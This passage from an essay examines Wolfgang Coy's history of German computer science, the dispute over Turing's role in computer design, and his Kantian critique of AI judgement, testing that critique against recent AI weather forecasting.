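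Copeland could reply that these are details and that the great idea was a single machine for every task. Haigh answers that Charles Babbage had this idea in the nineteenth century, and that von Neumann already knew of several machines that took their instructions from a tape. Turing, unlike Babbage, had a proof that one machine could do the work of every other. But an engineer could build EDVAC without that proof, so Haigh has the better case on where the design came from.

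Edgar Daylight, another historian of computing, thinks the question is too crude. Haigh and Mark Priestley argued in a 2020 column that von Neumann found the universal machine "simple and neat" but did not learn from it how to design a computer. Daylight agrees, if the question needs a yes or no, but adds that documents cannot settle everything because some knowledge, such as von Neumann's feeling for engineering, is never written down. In his 1994 sentence, Coy treats the EDVAC design, the universal machine and the stored-program computer as one concept, a habit that *Less is more in the Fifties* (2017) criticises because it hides how much early computers differed.

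By 2004 Coy was more careful, calling the universal machine "a notion sometimes over-interpreted", without saying by whom. In the next sentence he still says that von Neumann turned Turing's "logical construct" into practical guidelines, which is close to Copeland's view.

Haigh also explains why the direct line from Turing came to look natural. In the 1950s, people who wanted to make computing a university subject needed a theory that belonged neither to engineering nor to applied mathematics, and they found one in Turing's paper. In 1965 the ACM, the main American computing society, named its highest award after him. Grassmuck dates Turing's rediscovery to the 1980s, after Hodges's biography. That date may be right for cultural studies, but it is too late for computer science.

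The name "Turing Galaxy" can still be defended despite all this. Grassmuck defends it by arguing that nobody can improve on Turing's account of what is computable, whoever built the first computer. On that defence, the name is a tribute to Turing's theory, and Coy's second step is true of what computers can do but doubtful as history.

### How Informatik became a discipline

Turing figures much less in Coy's history of German computer science. Allied law had forbidden Germans to build computers after the war, and by the 1960s West German companies and public offices were using large machines, mostly from IBM, without enough trained people to run them. In July 1968 the federal research minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, opened a conference in Berlin and became the first to use the word *Informatik* officially for a new university discipline. In the 2004 paper, Coy dates the start of the discipline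 to 1969, with federal funding for eighteen university working groups, while his earlier "Defining Discipline" gives the number as fifty between 1970 and 1975. The eighteen may have been the first round.

The German name for computer science, *Informatik*, came from France. Philippe Dreyfus seems to have coined *informatique* in 1962, and in 1967 the Académie Française defined it as the science of the rational treatment of information, especially by automatic machines. The definition also mentions human knowledge, communication, and technical, economic and social uses. The Germans adopted the word but used it to mean American computer science, which left most of those uses out. Wolfgang Giloi of the Technical University of Berlin wrote in 1969 that *Informatik* obviously had to mean the same as "Computer Science" in the United States. He then admitted that Americans did not agree on what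 computer science was.

Coy concludes that the founders defined Informatik by what they excluded. They separated it from cybernetics, semiotics, business data processing, operations research, information theory and many other neighbouring fields, and gave only formal logic and the theory of computation more than a marginal place. In practice, Informatik was whatever the founding committees and the new professors did. Many of these professors were mathematicians or engineers by training, and Coy calls the process "much more a social selection than a scientific distinction". Employers wanted graduates who knew COBOL, the usual language for business programs, and OS/360, IBM's operating system. The universities largely ignored both, along with the study of organisations, teamwork and working conditions. Coy calls the result an "application gap", and in 2004 he thought it still existed.

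Coy's best evidence is the curriculum that nearly all the departments adopted. German universities add up the weekly hours from each semester, so a total of 80 over two years means about 20 hours a week.

| Part of the degree | Total weekly hours | Hours of genuine Informatik | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |
| Next two years | 72 | 24 | 33% |

Less than three tenths of the degree was Informatik proper. Coy remarks that more tolerant neighbouring disciplines could easily have absorbed the subject as a specialisation. He blames the thin programme on the founders' success in keeping other subjects out, but the figures fit another explanation equally well, which is that a new subject may have had few courses ready. Coy also had a stake in the argument because he helped build the Bremen degree. Still, he shows that the founders left out subjects that employers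 and users needed, and that they had no agreed definition of the field to justify doing so.

### Cybernetics in West and East Germany

Cybernetics was the most ambitious of the excluded neighbouring fields. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener presented it in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its basic idea was feedback, in which a system measures the effects of its actions and corrects itself, as an anti-aircraft gun does when it follows a plane. Wiener had also thought about digital computers during the war, but Vannevar Bush turned down his proposal and steered him towards work on anti-aircraft guns.

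Coy thinks cybernetics aimed "too high and too low at the same time". Its supporters wanted to explain everything from radio receivers to psychology and ethnography, a project too vague to fit in any university department. As a practical method, feedback was narrow compared with software, which programmers can adapt to almost any task. West German universities saw no need for two closely related disciplines, and cybernetics declined once Informatik had federal money. The names were not yet settled, however, and the Technical University of Berlin, where Giloi was sure of the American model, initially called its computer science department *Kybernetik*.

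In the East, politics first blocked cybernetics and then favoured it. A Soviet article of 1952 denounced it as a bourgeois pseudo-science. Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy, which sounded like an attack on the official materialist philosophy. Self-organising systems also did not fit a doctrine of strict cause and effect. Engineers and scientists were less troubled because they saw its practical use. Attitudes changed after the break with Stalinism, partly because of a 1958 book by the Soviet author I. A. Poletaev that also appeared in German. In East Berlin, the philosopher Georg Klaus defended cybernetics from a Marxist position at Humboldt University, where Coy later held a chair.

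According to Coy, Informatik was "beyond reach" as a degree subject in East Germany because the state wanted to distinguish itself from the West. Some faculties instead took the names of cybernetics and automatic control, which seemed to promise a computerised planned economy. The word *Informatik* did appear in print, however. Coy's bibliographies include a Soviet work that an East German state publisher brought out under that title in about 1970, and the proceedings of a 1971 conference on Informatik in the East German city of Halle.

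This comparison supports Coy's view of the discipline more strongly than the disputes over definitions do. Both states wanted to use computers, but they gave the subject different names and placed it alongside different disciplines, so the machines alone cannot have determined what a science of computing had to be.

### AI and the dream of complete automation

The founders also took a narrow view of the subject's purpose. In "Defining Discipline" Coy writes that Informatik spent its first decades pursuing complete automation in the spirit of Taylorism, the American school of management that divided work into small prescribed steps. Computer scientists tried to avoid human intervention and generally saw it as an irritation in a clean process. Coy finds this attitude in the slogans of artificial intelligence, the paperless office, automatic data processing, computer-integrated manufacturing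 and intelligent agents.

Artificial intelligence only partly fits the list. Some AI researchers wanted machines that work without people, but Turing's child machine was to learn from a teacher, and the machine in his imitation game has to converse with a person. Coy's verdict that most of these projects were dreams of the past also no longer holds for two of the five slogans. AI produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, and software agents now complete long programming tasks on their own.

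Coy's paper quotes a better guess about agents, a definition of Informatik that the computer scientist Wilfried Brauer proposed in 1996. In this definition, the subject deals with systems of "in some sense intelligent and autonomous" agents, which communicate with each other and their surroundings and are meant to support people. The definition thus allows for machines that act on their own without making it a goal to remove human beings. Coy thought the profession might come to accept it, since Brauer was always ahead of his time.

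## How Coy uses this history to criticise AI

Coy's main objection to AI would stand even if computers could calculate everything calculable. He makes it in the second half of the 2009 essay, where he turns from Turing to the philosopher Immanuel Kant and to Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born pioneer of cybernetics. The argument has four steps:

1. Thinking includes deciding what to do, and logic alone can't settle that.
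2. Some questions are undecidable, which means that no rule forces an answer on us and we have to choose one.
3. Whoever chooses is responsible for the choice.
4. So ethics would remain even after someone had computed everything computable. It takes judgement, and educating people's judgement takes a lifetime.

### Kant's questions

Coy writes that Kant saw thinking as more than logic, because people also think in order to evaluate, decide and act. He quotes Kant's warning that nobody can judge objects with logic alone, and then Kant's three questions: What can I know? What should I do? What can I hope? In Coy's summary, reason regulates logical thinking, and understanding makes analysis possible. Once people know the facts and the possible actions, they use judgement (*Urteilskraft*) to weigh them. Judgement relies on how things appear to the senses, so even careful judgement rests on what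 merely seems to be the case.

Coy thinks computers should help with the question of what we can know, which makes it easier to work out what we should do. They leave the question of hope untouched. Kant later added a fourth question, "What is the human being?", and Coy holds that neither formal logic nor Informatik can answer it: "Every comparison with the computer only leads astray." Two pages earlier, he had used a schoolchild to explain the Turing machine. The two passages are compatible only because the schoolchild stands for a person calculating, not a whole person.

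Coy says that judgement comes from lifelong education, experience and practice, but he then quotes a remark by Kant that fits poorly with this view. Kant says that a lack of judgement is what people call stupidity and that nothing can cure it. Coy notes that this doesn't sound very hopeful. Kant's remark is compatible with Coy's view only if practice can improve whatever judgement a person already has.

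### Von Foerster's twist

Von Foerster called a machine trivial if it does exactly what it should, and liked to give Rolls-Royce engines as an example. Coy adds that a Turing machine is also trivial with respect to its next step, because its table fixes that step. But the halting problem shows that no general method can determine whether any given Turing machine will ever finish.

Here von Foerster adds what Coy calls his twist by classing all "interesting" questions as undecidable, which shifts the subject from what logic can't decide to what a person ought to do. Some of these questions are about the world, such as whether there was a Big Bang or whether gods exist. Coy says the observation would be too easy if it ended there. He finds it exciting when the question demands action, such as whether to marry, have an operation, or emigrate. People have to decide without unambiguous instructions.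 For von Foerster this opens a "space of freedom", and anyone who uses that freedom is responsible for the result. Coy concludes that Turing's thesis about the mind, and some of the hopes of AI with it, dissolve in von Foerster's ethics.

### Two meanings of "undecidable"

In logic, only an infinite class of questions can be undecidable. A single yes-or-no question that has an answer is decidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. We may not know which, but decidability only requires that a correct procedure exists. Likewise, a table of the right answers is enough to decide a finite list of questions.

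So if "Should I emigrate?" has a right answer, it is decidable in the logician's sense. If it has none, it isn't undecidable in that sense either, because every question in an undecidable class has a right answer. In the halting problem, for example, each machine either halts or runs for ever. Von Foerster means that there is no agreed rule for making a particular choice. That is common, but no theorem establishes it, and it can change when people agree on a rule. The question about the Big Bang fits neither meaning, since astronomers can look for evidence.

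The difference matters most for freedom. Logical undecidability leaves us ignorant in some cases, but it doesn't let us choose the answer. Someone who says a machine halts when it actually runs for ever is mistaken. Responsibility doesn't depend on undecidability either. If a hospital ranked transplant patients by a formula that always gave a definite result, the people who chose the formula would still have to answer for it.

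Von Foerster also says that only we can decide such questions, because no formalism compels an answer. But nothing compels a machine to give a particular answer either, and a program can always pick one at random, so the argument doesn't show that machines can't choose. Its point about responsibility is the part a critic of AI can use. People who let a machine choose for them have also made a decision, and they can't say that logic forced it on them.

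Turing's thesis about the mind also survives, because it concerns how a brain arrives at a choice, and a choice can follow computable steps even if no rule determines which option is right. Turing made much the same distinction in 1950 between rules of conduct and laws of behaviour. In a footnote, Coy sets aside the debate over whether free will is fully conscious or has roots deeper in the brain. He compares free will to breathing, which we can stop for a while but not for good. But Coy doesn't ask whether a machine could carry out the same steps as the brain.

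### Does the conclusion need Turing?

Coy's claim that ethics would remain after all the computing was done doesn't need a theorem about Turing machines. A patient's chances of surviving an operation can be calculated, but whether those chances are good enough depends on what she wants from the rest of her life. Somebody has to supply a goal or a rule before a calculation can be used to choose an action. If that goal or rule comes from another calculation, then that calculation needs one too.

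This argument isn't enough to establish the stronger claim that only human beings can judge. People also get their goals from upbringing and experience, among other things, and Turing's child machine was supposed to learn in a similar way. Someone could accept the argument and still think that machines can acquire judgement. Coy would need a further argument to refute that view, and the essay doesn't contain one.

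The best defence of Coy is that he never offers a proof. He writes that the ethical category of questions we must decide "is mirrored" in the logical category of undecidable ones, which claims only a likeness between them. He also acknowledges that von Foerster moves from one kind of undecidability to the other. On this reading, Turing's theorem counts against the old expectation that calculation could settle disputes. In the medal speech Coy recalls that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher, wanted to reduce language to logical building blocks so that two people in a dispute could say "calculemus" (let us calculate) and find out who was right. Turing showed that no general procedure of this kind exists even for formal logic, where every term is exact. Anyone who promises one for ethics therefore has to show that it works, and can't assume that calculation can settle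 every clear question.

Coy could have given the analogy a more technical basis. Suppose a moral rule forbids programs from ever doing a certain thing, and let a printed symbol stand for the forbidden act. Turing's result about printing then implies that no procedure can check every program against even this simple rule. This limits what we can know about programs, but it doesn't determine which acts we should forbid, and engineers can still restrict themselves to programs they can check.

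### A subject for judgement

Coy had already drawn practical consequences in the 2001 essay on teaching. Coy argues there that programming requires someone to state a task as a strict calculation, free of context. This was fairly easy while computers only did sums. The further computers move into working life, the vaguer the tasks become and the more the context matters. Banks, for example, have their own rounding rules, which suit decimal arithmetic better than binary. A car's anti-lock brakes need an answer within a fixed time. Legal, political and above all economic constraints may restrict a programmer even more.

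In Coy's account, university teaching had ignored nearly all of this except speed and memory. Employers complained that graduates lacked communication skills and practice in teamwork. Coy demanded that every Informatik department at least set up "computing and society" as a separate subject, as Bremen had done. It should teach those skills, reflect on the discipline as a whole, and develop "critical judgement", by which he means the ability to recognise conflicts in a concrete situation, analyse them and make value judgements about them.

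Coy thinks every other course should deal with social questions, but that a separate one is still needed, because information law, economics, working conditions and professional ethics are too much material to pick up in passing, and a complex field has to divide its labour. FIfF quoted this passage at length when explaining why he deserved the medal. A separate course also lets the other professors leave ethics to a colleague, a drawback Coy doesn't discuss.

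He wanted students to get used to questions without a "one best way", a phrase familiar from Taylorism, and to accept that their judgements might differ. He borrowed mock hearings from the lawyers, in which students argue both sides of a current controversy about information technology. He also suggested surveys of the people affected, and lectures that present a problem as a story. He gives only brief evidence that this works, writing "We have had good experiences with it."

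The essay's title, "Neither complete nor free of contradiction", plays on Gödel's theorem. In the closing lines, Coy explains that teaching will never be complete as long as it stays correct, and that lively teaching will meet with *Widerspruch*, which in German means both a logical contradiction and an objection from the audience. Coy was already using a double meaning to move from logic to life in 2001, as he did again with "undecidable" in 2009, but his 2001 argument did not depend on it.

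### Dialogue instead of proof

In his 2018 medal speech, Coy makes the case for judgement without using the undecidability analogy. He includes Gödel and Turing in a history of logic, but uses that history to describe a habit of mind he calls "monological and monotone". A mathematician wants correct results and can find them alone, undisturbed by what anyone else is thinking. Logicians call a system monotonic if new premises never cancel an earlier conclusion, which may be what Coy means by the second word. In a practical dispute, a new fact can overturn a conclusion.

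Coy finds even the philosophers' dialogues lacking. Plato's are often just a way of insisting on being right, since the young pupil has to agree with Socrates. The mathematician Paul Lorenzen turned proof into a dialogue between two sides, but in Coy's words "he argues with himself". Coy prefers the teaching of critical thinking in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia, which combines clean logic with openness to other people's arguments.

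The ethics group of the German computing society, to which Coy belonged, had worked along these lines since 2009. It writes one-page descriptions of a conflict and gives them to three or four people, who must decide whether to act and how. They have to stick to facts and valid reasoning, and answer truthfully if asked about their interests. Ideally they reach a consensus they can act on together. So Coy still requires logic in the discussion but doesn't expect it to supply the result.

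In Coy's experience, these discussions tend to start with everybody saying the case is clear. Then someone asks one person to explain what is clear, and another replies that it isn't like that at all. In one discussion, which included the society's president, the participants took three quarters of an hour to establish what the case was about, and they still had no solution. Coy thinks systems go wrong for the same reason: people have misunderstood the requirements, or the requirements were stupid, and nobody talked about them beforehand.

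This argument is better than the one of 2009 because it relies on something anyone can observe in a meeting and explains why judgement needs practice with other people. But it still rests on Coy's own experience, and he doesn't compare students who had such training with students who didn't. In 2023, Class, Coy and colleagues reprinted the speech in *Gewissensbisse* ("Pangs of conscience"), which contains fifty cases for schools, universities and companies. In one example from the introduction, a team leader called Ceyda must decide whether to release a prestige product after her firm has cut the testing short.

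### Big data and the weather

Coy's most specific claims about modern AI come from a lecture at FIfF's 2016 conference. *An den Enden der Informatik* (2017), published in FIfF-Kommunikation, summarises the lecture in the third person, so the wording may not be his. One belief he criticises is that with enough customer data nobody needs to program or understand mathematics any more, because the next step will be clear from the data. He finds this belief mainly on company boards and at the level just below them. Coy answers that data need a method of evaluation. He considers the available methods to be heuristics, rules of thumb that give only vague predictions, and not algorithms, which compute a definite value in finitely many steps.

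Coy's example was weather forecasting, which he had followed since his student days in Darmstadt, where the meteorologists shared a department with the mathematicians. For decades the meteorologists asked for more sensors and computers, yet most of them admitted that nobody could predict the weather precisely more than 20 days ahead, and the next day's forecast still changed by the hour. Coy was impressed that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had won at chess and Go. But he thought it "greatly exaggerated" to say that such networks could make reliable predictions from large data sets and make our theories obsolete.

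Forecasters have since tested this. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a conventional system, the IFS, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics. The centre started its machine-learning project in June 2023 (Chantry, 2026), and its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) was in regular service by 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS improved on physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. ECMWF says the system produces a 15-day forecast in minutes. A version that runs 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather has been operational since July 2025 (Kocsis and Baran, 2026, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*).

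The figure of 20 per cent is a best case. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's medium-range errors were typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the IFS's for most variables, both at the surface and higher up. So Coy was wrong about reliable prediction, at least in the field he chose. A neural network trained on past weather now forecasts the weather better than a physics-based model on most measures, for the days that matter to most people.

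Coy has a better case on theory. AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of more than 50 years of past weather that Pinnington (2026), in *introduction to Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP)*, describes as "blended observations and physics", so its training data already contain the theory it might seem to replace. At its launch, the 51-forecast version also used a coarser grid than the physics-based system, 31 kilometres against 9, and ECMWF called the physics-based system "indispensable" for fine detail. In early tests in the United States, a combined system did better than either AI or physics alone, according to Shimabukuro (2026), a blog post written with an AI assistant. But Pinnington describes a system that forecasts directly from observations, and if it catches up with the others, this defence of theory will be much weaker.

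The limit of 20 days has held up so far. ECMWF's review of 2025 found less progress in weeks three and four than in week two, even for average conditions, and described that range as very challenging.

Coy's contrast between heuristics and algorithms doesn't help him here. By his own definition, both systems run algorithms, since each computes its forecast in finitely many steps. The forecast is uncertain because the measurements are incomplete and the model is only approximate. Hourly changes don't show that the method is bad either, since new measurements should change a forecast. Only his warning about predicting customers remains. Meteorologists have decades of consistent records and can compare every forecast with the weather that follows. A company that wants to predict its customers may have neither advantage, so the success of AIFS doesn't prove that corporate boards were right.

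### Two cars on one road

A better forecast helps with Kant's question about knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether to evacuate a town. Coy's complaint about self-driving cars in the same lecture concerns decisions of that kind. He said television viewers were being asked whether they would rather shoot down a full Boeing or risk its coming down on a full stadium, as if this were the question that computer-controlled systems raised. He found it indefensible to talk as though ethics could be an algorithm. FIfF-Kommunikation reports his counterexample, in which two cars from different manufacturers and different parts of the world, with quite different ethics, meet on the same road. "We would probably not want to sit in these cars," he said.

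Coy's example is weaker than the claim. Two incompatible programs are dangerous whether they contain ethics or radio protocols, and the usual remedy is a common standard. Human drivers with different moral views can share roads because they follow the same traffic rules. A state could likewise require every car to follow one set of rules, which would prevent the collision of ethics that Coy describes.

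The case supports Coy in that someone would still have to choose the rules. Whether to protect passengers or pedestrians is the sort of question his discussion groups practise on, and whoever decides it is responsible for what the cars then do. Turing's example of a traffic light that shows red and green at once is a better objection than the two cars. A manufacturer can program a response to that fault, but cannot foresee every situation that would need one.

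### Machines that argue

Coy has apparently said nothing in public about language models since 2022. The 2023 casebook includes a case called "Machine homework", but its contents page doesn't list who wrote each case. In the slides for his 2019 talk *Ein Gefühl vollumfänglicher Sprachlosigkeit* ("A feeling of complete speechlessness") (Coy 2019), he put artificial intelligence, deep learning and "algorithm ethics" on a bingo card of buzzwords, which conveys his mood but not an argument.

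He came closest to the subject in the medal speech. After describing how misunderstandings lead to badly built systems, Coy said that machine learning "probably" wouldn't help. The week before, he had come across a system that used a search engine to collect arguments for opposing positions on controversial topics. He called the idea sick, apologised to any colleagues in the room who might be involved, and predicted that it wouldn't work.

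This was wrong as a technical forecast. Language models can now write the arguments on both sides of almost any dispute within seconds, and they can also prompt a group to explain what exactly it finds so clear. That could well have shortened Coy's three quarters of an hour. His own rules for such discussions suggest a narrower objection. Participants have to disclose their interests and should end up acting together, but a model that supplies arguments isn't affected by what the group decides.
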